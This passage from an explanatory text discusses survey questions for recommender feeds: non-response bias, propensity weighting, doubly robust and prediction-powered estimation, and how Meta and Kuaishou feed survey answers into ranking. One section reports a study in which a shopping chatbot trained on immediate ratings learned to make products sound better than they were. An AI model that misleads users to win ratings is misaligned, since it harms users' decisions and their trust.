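| Plus worth-your-time answer | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus interest answer | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

One answer to the return question removed almost a quarter of the model's errors. The other two made no statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

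The return question had an obvious advantage, because it names the outcome that the model predicts. Someone about to go on holiday or delete the app knows something that 28 days of data don't show. But that is information about the user, and a ranking needs information about the videos. One can split user $u$'s answer about video $i$ into parts:

$$a_{ui}=m+h_u+v_{ui}+e_{ui}$$

Here $m$ is the average answer, $h_u$ is this user's general readiness to return, $v_{ui}$ is what this video adds for this user, and $e_{ui}$ is noise. For two videos $i$ and $j$ shown to the same user, the difference is

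$$a_{ui}-a_{uj}=(v_{ui}-v_{uj})+(e_{ui}-e_{uj})$$

A user's general readiness to return is the same for every video, so it cancels out when comparing videos for that user. If devoted users answered "very likely" after every video and bored users answered "unlikely" after every video, the answers would predict retention very well but be useless for choosing what to show.

The return answers were of some use. In a 14-day A/B test, a ranking rule built on them reduced presses of "not interested" by 2.6%. But it raised sessions per user by only 0.03%, far less than the five-point gain in accuracy might suggest.

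The interest question barely helped to predict who would return, yet Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that retention improved every time Meta used predicted answers to it. A question can therefore help to pick videos that bring users back even if it doesn't identify which users will return. Only an experiment on the ranking itself can show whether a question helps in this way. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention while others did not, depending on the wording and on whether they counted views or visits.

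### Whose goal the return question serves

A platform earns money when people return, so a question about returning may measure the company's interest better than the user's. Research on regret supports this worry. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, a 2024 analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, found that viewing recommended content and reading comment threads were among the activities people regretted most. They felt less regret about messaging and searching. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a study of 86,402 sessions of app use in which how meaningful or problematic a session felt depended on whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit, not on the session's length.

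The return question can't separate habit from purpose, because "how likely" prompts users to predict what they will do, whether or not they want to do it. Someone who is trying to use the app less, and failing, should honestly answer "very likely". Asking other users whether they *want* to come back for such videos would help. Videos that score high on expecting to return but low on wanting to would be good candidates for what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreish content.

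Even a habitual user can still say that a post would not bring them back, because the question is about posts like the one just shown. They can't express this by watching a video to the end. Bakhshi and colleagues limit their claim to short-term return and say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

A more serious problem is that choosing questions by how well they predict retention rejects any question that reveals a conflict between what users value and what brings them back. Facebook met such a conflict when it demoted "bad for the world" posts. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020) quotes an internal memo that called the results good except for "a decrease in sessions". The worth-your-time question did not improve Meta's retention model, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 that reduced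 views of misinformation by 12% by using predicted answers to such a question to rank political content.

TikTok uses different survey questions for different goals. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it asks some viewers whether they liked a video and others whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then gets a list of reasons, such as hateful, violent or sexually suggestive content. *USM* reports that the share of "like" answers closely follows the number of daily users, and that the problems people report closely follow the results of TikTok's safety monitoring, but it gives no figures for either relationship.

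A platform can also choose a question because it gives a convenient answer. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that a team can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The answers may still be true, but choosing the question this way weakens the claim that the company demoted posts because users asked it to.

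### Options, and whose reaction to ask about

Several workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low standard that many forgettable videos meet. If 90% of answers are fours and fives and the platform counts both as satisfied, its model mostly learns to recognise the worst tenth of videos. This may be one reason the worth-your-time answers added so little to Meta's predictions.

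YouTube dealt with bunching by offering mostly positive answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". On this scale, a four or five identifies the best videos. But dull and offensive videos both get "not good", so a platform that also wants to find harmful videos needs a separate question like TikTok's.

Platforms also treat neutral answers differently, which changes what their models learn. Kuaishou offers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain", so that people without a clear opinion don't have to invent one. TikTok offers "neither like nor dislike", but groups those answers with the likes because its model is trained to predict active dislike. Meta left neutral answers to the return question out of its training data because including them made the model worse at distinguishing positive from negative answers.

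It also matters whose reaction the question is about. Workshop participants had often found that users gave significantly different answers when asked directly whether a post made them angry and when asked whether it would anger other people. Researchers have long used the indirect form because people may be reluctant to admit to a reaction themselves. But users then have to guess how strangers will react, and they may expect a post to anger others even if it doesn't anger them. The direct form is better for personalising a feed, while the indirect form makes more sense for a score that stays the same for every viewer.

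### Asking at once or later

Meta asked viewers straight after the video because people soon forget what they saw and how they felt. But there is a strong reason to wait before asking chatbot users, who often can't tell whether advice was good until they have acted on it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two shopping chatbots in a study with 200 people. They had trained one on simulated customers' immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after those customers saw how a purchase turned out. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

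| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots looked equally good in immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed by more than a point because the first chatbot had learned to make products sound better than they were. The shopping was imaginary and participants chose from prepared exchanges, so the gap may be a different size for real purchases. Still, collecting more immediate ratings would not have revealed the problem.

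Some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one, which gives users time to reflect but misses everyone who never comes back. A platform could instead ask users right away to predict how they will feel later. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of a film site guessed their own future ratings. When at least thirty days passed between guess and rating, the guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.55 for matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts ratings from patterns in other people's. However, the guesses were no better at putting films in order, which is what a feed has to do. They got 67% of the ordering right, compared with 69% for matrix factorisation.

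### Checking a question before training on it

A team should first write down what the answers ought to predict, including at least one outcome that the question doesn't name. Otherwise it can keep trying wordings until one fits. If it tests twenty questions unrelated to the outcome, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. The question it selects therefore needs a second test on fresh answers.

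After interviews in each main language, a small pilot can show whether answers bunch at one end of the scale and whether people skip the question more after some kinds of video. The team should ask some users about several videos, because a user's answers can't help to order their feed if they hardly vary. It should also repeat some questions about the same video to see how often people contradict themselves, since no model can predict their answers well if they do so often.

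People who say they are likely to return may do so partly because they were asked, which would make the question look more predictive than it is. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, a marketing study that MarketingProfs reprinted, recommends keeping a control group that never gets the question. The team can use other data to estimate how the control group would have answered, then check whether these estimates predict the group's behaviour as well as similar estimates do for people who were asked.

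The last check is a small A/B test of a ranking that uses the predicted answers. The team should judge the new ranking partly by a question left out of training, because a feed built to raise "likely to return" answers will probably raise them, just as YouTube's switch to watch time raised watch time. If users of the new feed also say more often that the videos were worth their time, the return question has measured something they value.

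## Few answers from unrepresentative users, and how to correct for them

Even a well-tested question gets very few answers. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, because each one interrupts the user, and Li and colleagues report that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. A billion views yield at most 100,000 answers, which is plenty for measuring average satisfaction. But someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most three or four times a year, so Kuaishou can't learn one person's tastes from their answers alone.

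Response rates for other surveys are not much higher. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports a rate of roughly 2% for a large recommender at Google. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives averages of 0.75% for online surveys and 4.4% for postal surveys.

Asking users less often doesn't necessarily get more of them to answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, an academic project that emails subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press articles and sends them one short survey a week. The survey covers its topics in a five-week cycle, with one question on each, so even a subscriber who completed every survey would answer a given question only about ten times a year. Subscribers agreed to take part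 in research, but they are unpaid and few complete the surveys, so the team is considering incentives. Kuaishou sends so many questionnaires that it gets enough answers even when 98% are ignored, but a small service can't rely on volume. The answers also matter more to POPROX because many readers only skim the headlines in the email and leave no clicks to learn from.

Having few survey answers also makes models harder to check. To check whether a model puts one user's videos in the right order, TikTok would need several survey answers from that user, which it rarely has. Yu and colleagues therefore test the order against likes, shares, dislikes and reports, the signals the survey was meant to improve on.

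More answers would reduce the noise but not the non-response bias. At Google, response rates were higher in the parts of the survey data with higher satisfaction scores. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found signs of the same pattern at a customer chat service, where customers who gave no rating probably had worse experiences than those who gave one. That evidence is weaker because it relies on a model's predictions of the missing ratings.

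The bias can also favor people with negative opinions. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent election polls to 10 million people, and about 2.4 million replied. It predicted a clear defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won 62% of the vote. The mailing lists left out many poorer voters, but *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) cites research that attributes most of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to send in their answers.

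### Propensity weighting

The standard correction weights each answer by the inverse of the probability that a user like the one who gave it would answer. If one in a hundred users of some kind responds, each of their responses gets a weight of 100.

Suppose a platform asks $N$ people whether they are satisfied. Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is satisfied and 0 if not, let $R_i$ be 1 if that person answers, and let $p_i$ be the chance that they do. The weighted estimate is

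$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i R_i/p_i}$$

Only people who answer contribute to either sum. Over many repetitions, $R_i$ averages $p_i$, so $R_i y_i/p_i$ averages $y_i$. On average, therefore, the top sum equals the number of satisfied people among everyone asked, including those who ignored the survey, and the bottom sum equals $N$.

Take 10,000 people, half of them heavy users, who answer 4% of the time, and half light users, who answer 1% of the time.

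| Group | Asked | Satisfied in truth | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 80% | 200 | 160 | 25 |
| Light users | 5,000 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 250 answers, 185 were satisfied, a raw rate of 74%. Weighting 160 of those satisfied answers by 25 and the other 25 by 100 gives the correct rate, (160 × 25 + 25 × 100) / 10,000, or 65%.

Now suppose that satisfied light users answer at a rate of 1.6% and dissatisfied ones at 0.4%. The platform still gets 50 answers from light users, but 40 of them now come from satisfied users. The weights stay at 25 and 100 because light users as a group still answer 1% of the time. The weighted figure becomes (4,000 + 4,000) / 10,000, or 80%, while the true figure is still 65%. The platform can't detect the error from its data, because it would get the same answers if 80% of light users really were satisfied.

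The method therefore assumes that, among people who look the same in the platform's data, those who answer and those who don't are equally satisfied. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a misleading name because some groups can still answer much more than others. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of answering, which is called positivity. Kuaishou violates this second assumption by never surveying people who skip a video immediately, so weighting can't recover their opinions.

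A platform can work out how much its estimate would change if the first assumption failed. If a share $s$ of the answers are positive, and satisfied people answer $k$ times as often as dissatisfied ones, the true share of satisfied people is $s/(s+k(1-s))$. For the light users in the second case, $s$ is 0.8. The formula gives 80% with $k=1$, 67% with $k=2$, and the true 50% with $k=4$. The platform can't learn the right $k$ from the survey, but reporting the range is more honest than reporting 80% with a small margin of error.

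### Estimating the weights and limiting them

Platforms have to use what they know about each user to estimate the chance that the user will answer. With two groups, they can count how many people in each group answered. But ten age bands, twenty regions and five levels of activity make 1,000 groups, many of which would contain no answers. Platforms therefore usually train a model, often a logistic regression, on who answered and who did not.

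Such a model can predict responses fairly well and still leave the weighted sample lopsided. Covariate balancing propensity scores, which Meta used for its return question, deal with this by building balance into the estimation. With $x_i$ for a user's characteristics and $\pi_i$ for the estimated chance of answering, the weights have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{R_i\,x_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_i x_i$$

The left side is a weighted total over the people who answered, and the right side is the total over everyone asked. If the people asked average 40 minutes a day in the app, the weighted respondents must average 40 minutes too. Bakhshi and colleagues print a slightly different condition, $\sum_i(R_i-\pi_i)x_i=0$, which ordinary logistic regression already satisfies. Dividing each term by $\pi_i$ gives the balance condition.

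Meta balanced age, region, time on the platform, and levels of engagement and consumption. It then checked that the weighted average of each characteristic was within 0.1 standard deviations of its target. For example, if daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, its weighted average must be within three minutes of the target. This is a useful check on the weights, but it doesn't test the assumption behind them. In the failed example above, the weighted sample has exactly the right mix of heavy and light users, yet its estimate is still off by 15 points.

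Very large weights also let a handful of people dominate the result. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, estimates how many equally weighted answers would give the same precision. For the 250 answers in the example, it is 160. Platforms often cap the largest weights to reduce this loss of precision. A cap of 50 would raise the effective sample size to 225 and shrink the margin of error from about 7.5 points to 6. But light users would again count for too little, and in the original example, where weighting had given the correct 65%, the estimate would be 70%.

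A characteristic that predicts who answers but is unrelated to satisfaction makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias, so Sarig and colleagues advise leaving it out. TikTok found that the number of surveys a user had already submitted was one of the best predictors of whether they would answer another. That number should be used for weighting only if frequent answerers also differ from other users in how satisfied they are.

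### Weighting the answers that train a model

A recommender needs predictions for individual users and items as well as an average. The same weights can correct a model that predicts survey answers, such as the one YouTube trains to fill in missing ratings. The training loss multiplies the error on each answer by $1/p$, where $p$ is the user's chance of answering. An error on a user with a 1% chance of answering counts four times as much as the same error on a user with a 4% chance.

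In 2020, Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google tested this by training one neural network to predict both how satisfied a user would be and whether the user would answer a survey at all. They used the response prediction to weight the satisfaction prediction. Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, they trained the response task on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true rate. They also limited the weights tightly, raising any predicted response rate below the 25th percentile to that percentile and lowering any above the 75th to the 75th.

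Predictions improved for users who were unlikely to answer and did not get worse for those who were likely to. In a live A/B test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall, with a much larger drop among users with low response rates. It rose slightly in the group that answered most. A small loss for that group is unsurprising, because the old model had been fitted mainly to them and the new one gives more weight to everyone else.

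TikTok reported similar gains in 2024. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict who would submit a survey and used its predictions to weight the answers. The satisfaction model's AUC for identifying "I don't like it" answers rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to submit. In A/B tests, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%.

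The model was still far from accurate for the most reluctant quarter of users. It underpredicted their complaints about sexual content by 74% before weighting and by 46% afterwards. These users supply the fewest answers, so their figures are the noisiest. Yu and colleagues add that some people answer at random. Weighting can make this worse, because a random answer from someone who rarely responds counts for more than a careful answer from someone who responds often.

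Google and TikTok could check individual predictions only against answers they had received. Their results show that the weighted models do better for reluctant users who responded at least once, but not how well the models predict the opinions of people who never respond.

### A large survey that weighting did not correct

Weighted surveys can rarely be checked against the truth, but one survey of Facebook users could be. Each day from April 2020 to June 2022, Facebook invited a random sample of its adult American users to take a COVID-19 survey run by Carnegie Mellon University. About 40,000 people a day took part, according to *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*. Facebook never received their answers, but it calculated weights from what it knew about respondents' demographics.

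Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the weighted results with official vaccination counts. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 answers per round was about 4 points too high. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

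The error follows a simple formula. For an unweighted sample of $n$ people from a population of $N$,

$$\bar y_n-\bar y_N=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

$\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having a recorded answer and being vaccinated, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of vaccination status. With 255 million adults and 250,000 answers a week, the square root is about 32. Since $\sigma$ is close to 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

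Facebook's weights adjusted for age, gender, state and some other characteristics, but not education or race. After weighting, 21% of the sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Adding education and race would probably not have been enough, because a Census Bureau survey weighted by both and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

Part of the Facebook survey's error arose because it was meant to describe all American adults, some of whom don't use Facebook. A platform that surveys its users about their own feeds doesn't have that problem, but the users who answer still differ from those who don't, and there is no official count of satisfied users to check the results against. The platform also can't assume that the bias cancels out in trends. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also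 exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on a good model of who answers. One can also take the opposite approach, called outcome regression, and model what people would say, then average the predictions over everyone asked. Doubly robust estimation combines the two:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i)+\frac{R_i}{p_i}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

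The first term is the predicted answer $f(x_i)$ for each person. The second measures the prediction error among people who answered, with those people weighted to represent everyone.

In the original example, suppose the model correctly predicts 80% satisfaction for heavy users but wrongly predicts 60% for light users. The predictions average 70%. Among the 50 light users who answered, the model predicted 30 satisfied answers, but there were 25, a difference of −5. Multiplying by the weight of 100 and dividing by 10,000 people gives a correction of −5 points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 65%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero within each group, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The method therefore works if either the predictions or the weights are right.

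Neither method helps if satisfied people are more likely to answer than similar dissatisfied people. If 40 of the 50 light users who answer are satisfied, a model that correctly predicts 50% for all light users appears to be 15 answers too low. Correcting for this apparent error raises the overall estimate from the true 65% to 80%.

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), all at Google, compared these methods in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* by simulating 5,000 A/B tests, each with 10,000 users, of a change that had no effect on satisfaction. About 15% of users who got the change answered the survey, compared with 9% of the others, and answering was related to satisfaction. The table gives the errors in percentage points, first when the estimators could use the true causes of answering and then when they had only distorted measures of those causes. The typical error is the median size of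 the error across the tests.

| Method | Average error, true causes | Typical error, true causes | Average error, distorted | Typical error, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Outcome regression | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Doubly robust | −0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

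The raw comparison showed a seven-point improvement that did not exist. Users were randomly assigned to the two groups, but those who answered still differed between groups. Doubly robust estimation removed nearly all of the error on average, though single tests were still typically off by about six points. Adversarial balancing, which adjusts the weights until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish respondents from the full group, left more error on average but varied much less between tests. That steadiness was an advantage because each test had only a few hundred answers per group. With far more answers, the doubly robust estimate would become less noisy, while the bias left by the other methods would remain.

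If a platform surveys people in December and uses the results in March, its mix of users may also have changed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the doubly robust approach to correct for this change and selective answering together.

### Prediction-powered inference

A platform with a survey-prediction model can predict an answer for every view. It could average millions of these predictions, but any systematic error in the model would remain. It could also average only the true answers, but there are few of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine the two in *Prediction-Powered Inference*:

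$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)$$

The first term averages the predictions over $N$ views without answers. The second is the model's average error on the $n$ views with true answers.

For example, a model predicts that users were satisfied with 72% of ten million views. The platform also has true answers about 1,000 randomly chosen views. The model predicts 73% for those views, but the real figure is 66%, so the prediction is 7 points too high. The corrected estimate for all ten million views is 72 − 7 = 65%.

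The 1,000 answers alone would have given 66%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The margin for the combined estimate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its predictions. With ten million views the second part hardly matters. If the model explains a fifth of the variation in satisfaction, the margin falls to 2.6 points, as if the platform had collected 250 more answers. If it explains half, the margin falls to 2.1 points, which is worth 1,000 more.

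Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it noisier than one based on the answers alone. A later version therefore multiplies every prediction by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the noise. At 0 the predictions have no effect, and at 1 the formula is the same as the one above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this version to combine automatic scores with a small number of human judgments. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, when the data follow a bell curve, predictions are useful only if their correlation with the true answers exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. This threshold is 0.03 with 1,000 answers and 0.14 with 50.

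The model must not be trained on the answers that later correct it, or its errors will look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues tested this with data on house prices. In the setting with the least separate training data, they used the same prices to train the model and to correct it. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time then did so only about half of the time for most of the quantities they estimated. Keeping some survey responses out of training, as YouTube does, avoids the problem. A platform with too few answers to set any aside can divide them into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

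Prediction-powered inference is mathematically close to doubly robust estimation that assumes everyone is equally likely to answer. It corrects for the model's errors but not for differences in who responds, so a platform with a 2% response rate should also weight the second term, the correction calculated from users who answered. Even with weighting, the method fails if whether users answer depends on what they would say. When Song and colleagues made expensive houses two to ten times as likely to have a recorded price, every method they tried gave biased results, as did using the recorded prices alone.

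The method could also help chatbot developers, whose users rate few responses. An automatic judge could score a million responses, and developers could correct the average score with a few hundred ratings from users asked at random. The correction would be useful because such judges miss many responses that users dislike, as Hong and colleagues found. But it applies only to the average, so it can't identify which responses the judge got wrong. Similarly, correcting the average satisfaction score for a feed doesn't help determine which video to show next.

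### What asking at random repairs

Asking at random stops users from choosing which items they comment on, and recording who ignored the question makes propensity weighting possible. A platform can also ask some groups more often than others. In the example, asking 20,000 light users instead of 5,000 would bring in 200 answers instead of 50. The platform knows exactly how much more often it asked them, so it can correct for the difference without estimating anything. The extra answers make the result more precise, but they would have the same bias as the first 50 if satisfied users are more likely to respond.

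Surveying users at random doesn't reach people who have already left the platform, make anyone answer carefully, or make respondents comparable between two versions of a feed. A difference in response rates, like the 15% and 9% in the Google simulation, is a warning sign, but respondents may not be comparable even when the rates are equal. For example, a new feed could prompt additional satisfied users to answer and discourage an equal number of dissatisfied ones.

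The most direct remedy is to go back to a random sample of the people who didn't answer and try harder, for instance by paying them. In the example, weighting works when 50% of light users are satisfied both among those who answered and among those who didn't. It fails when 80% of those who answered are satisfied, but only about 50% of the 4,950 who didn't. Answers from 200 of those 4,950 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to reveal the 30-point gap. The platform could then use the 200 to represent everyone who had ignored the survey, bringing its estimate back to about 65%. Payment may attract careless answers, and some people will still refuse, but the platform would have to assume only that the people who didn't answer either time resemble those who did.

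## Turning survey answers into changes in a ranked feed

To rank a feed by satisfaction, a platform needs a predicted survey answer for every video on a user's shortlist, but the user may answer only a few questions a year. Meta and Kuaishou have published different solutions. Meta adds a small model on top of its main ranker that predicts survey answers, and uses the predictions to adjust the final scores. Kuaishou uses the answers to train the ranker itself.

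### A small model on top of the ranker

Meta built its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks the interest question in randomly selected viewing sessions and weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response. It then reduces the five-point answers to two classes, match and no match. This makes the training data less noisy but discards the difference between a mild yes and a strong one.

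The main ranker predicts how each user will react to each video. Meta feeds those predictions into the new model, along with information about the user's behaviour, the video and the user's apparent interests. The new model then estimates the probability that the user would call the video a match. Because the ranker has already learned from a huge number of user actions, the new model only has to learn how the ranker's predictions relate to survey answers. A few thousand answers a day can be enough for that, but would be far too few to train a ranker from scratch.

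Meta's model for the return question, which asks how likely users are to come back for similar posts, has a particularly simple form. Bakhshi and colleagues used logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{\hat p_{ui}}{1-\hat p_{ui}}=b+\sum_k w_k\,x_k(u,i)$$

Here $\hat p_{ui}$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ would answer "likely" or "very likely" about video $i$, $b$ is a constant, and each $x_k$ is an input such as the predicted chance of a like. The sum looks like a value formula, except that the weights come from survey answers instead of the platform's judgment. If people often comment on videos that would not bring them back, comments get a low or negative weight. But the model makes the same prediction for any two videos with the same inputs, even if users would answer differently about them.

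Before it had the interest model, Meta used hand-written rules to guess what interested people. When Meta checked the rules against survey answers, their precision was 48.3%, meaning users agreed with just under half of the matches the rules predicted. The rules' recall was 45.4%, meaning they found just under half of the real matches. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, recall to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

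These figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as matches. Out of 1,000 surveyed videos, the rules would have picked about 370 and been right about 180 of them. The model would have picked about 410 and been right about 260. The rules were a weak baseline, since predicting "no match" for every video would have been right 61% of the time.

Meta uses the predictions in both final ranking and candidate retrieval. In final ranking, the predicted match is an extra input to the value formula, which modestly boosts likely matches and moves likely mismatches down. This can only reorder videos that retrieval has already found, so Meta also uses the predictions to reorder each user's list of interests, then retrieves more videos that fit the interests at the top. It also trains some of its retrieval models to imitate the survey model's scores, a technique called knowledge distillation. Meta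 reports that Reels now shows more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

### Boosting and demoting

For the return question, Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted scores only when the model was fairly sure of the answer:

$$\text{new score}=\text{score}+\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \hat p>0.76\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } 0.38\le\hat p\le 0.76\\[2pt] -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if } \hat p<0.38\end{cases}$$

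They chose the thresholds by precision. Answers were positive 80% of the time when the prediction was above 0.76, and negative 60% of the time when it was below 0.38. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the boost, and $\beta$ sets the size of the demotion.

The table applies the rule to three videos with invented scores, using $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.5$.

| Video | Original score | Predicted chance of a positive answer | Adjustment | New score |
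|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Football highlights | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.44 | 0.81 | +0.05 | 0.49 |

The order reverses, with the guitar lesson moving from last to first. The rule changes a feed more when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large compared with the gaps between the original scores. With a boost of 0.02, the guitar lesson would reach only 0.46 and stay behind the football.

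The boost is all or nothing. The guitar lesson would get no boost if its prediction were 0.75 instead of 0.81. The demotion is gradual, so a video just below the lower threshold loses almost nothing. That makes sense because demotions rest on weaker evidence, with two in five predicted negative answers being wrong. A gradual penalty limits the damage in borderline cases.

### Training the ranker on the answers

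Li and colleagues designed Kuaishou's system, EASQ (short for "end-to-end alignment of user satisfaction via questionnaire"), to keep learning from new survey answers while the platform is running. It has no separate model to adjust the scores afterwards. Li and colleagues criticise systems that train a satisfaction model offline and then add it to the ranking system, because such a model can't keep up with new answers.

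The process starts with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which appears at the bottom of the player once someone has watched enough of the video. Users can answer with one tap while the video keeps playing.

Survey answers are so scarce that it is difficult to train one network on both answers and behaviour. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. If answers and behaviour share all the weights, the gradients from thousands of views swamp the gradient from one answer. Multiplying that answer's gradient by thousands would solve the problem, but one careless tap could then disturb the whole ranker.

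EASQ therefore gives the answers a side pathway of their own. In the main network, a large matrix $W_0$ turns information about the user and the video, $x$, into an internal representation $h=W_0x$. The side pathway produces a second representation from the same information:

$$h_{\text{side}}=BAx$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models with less compute, trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, as a side pathway to the original weights $W_0$. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights, while a side pathway of rank 8 contains only 16,000, which are easier to fit when data is scarce.

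The system then combines the two representations in two different ways:

$$h_{\text{main}}=h+\text{sg}(h_{\text{side}}),\qquad h_{\text{satis}}=\text{sg}(h)+h_{\text{side}}$$

The function $\text{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant during training. The network that ranks videos receives $h_{\text{main}}$, so it can use what the side pathway has learned, but training it on behaviour can't alter $A$ or $B$. A second network predicts satisfaction from $h_{\text{satis}}$, and training it on survey answers changes $A$ and $B$ but not $W_0$. Each network can therefore use the representation learned from the other's data without overwriting it.

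The ranking network gives each video a score $\hat y$, and the satisfaction network gives it a score $\hat s$. Both learn from pairs of videos, with a loss of the same form as the one for reward models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}=-\sum\log\sigma(\hat y_i-\hat y_j),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{satis}}=-\sum\log\sigma(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)$$

Video $i$ is the one that users' behaviour favoured in the first loss and the one with the better questionnaire answer in the second. Each network consists of several smaller "expert" networks and a router that sets how much each one contributes to a given prediction. The satisfaction network worked best with fewer experts than the ranking network, probably because there are too few questionnaire answers to train many.

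So far, the ranking network receives the side pathway's representation, but its only training target is behaviour, so it isn't trained to favour satisfying videos. EASQ adds a third loss to train it to do so.

### An altered DPO loss

The third loss is based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method for training chatbots on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a video with a better answer, $+$, and one with a worse answer, $-$, it is

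$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat y^+}{\hat s^+}-\log\frac{\hat y^-}{\hat s^-}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ is now DPO's constant, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1. The satisfaction network takes the place of DPO's reference model. A second stop-gradient ensures that this loss changes only the ranking network. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{satis}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, and Kuaishou orders the feed by $\hat y$ alone.

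The separation between behaviour and answers is therefore incomplete, because the third loss lets answers change the main ranker's weights, where they compete with behaviour. The constant $\lambda_2$ sets how much the answers count. When Li and colleagues increased it, rankings improved up to a point and then got worse.

In ordinary DPO the reference model is frozen. In EASQ it keeps learning, and one can work out what difference this makes by writing the two networks' preferences as

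$$a=\log\hat y^+-\log\hat y^-,\qquad b=\log\hat s^+-\log\hat s^-$$

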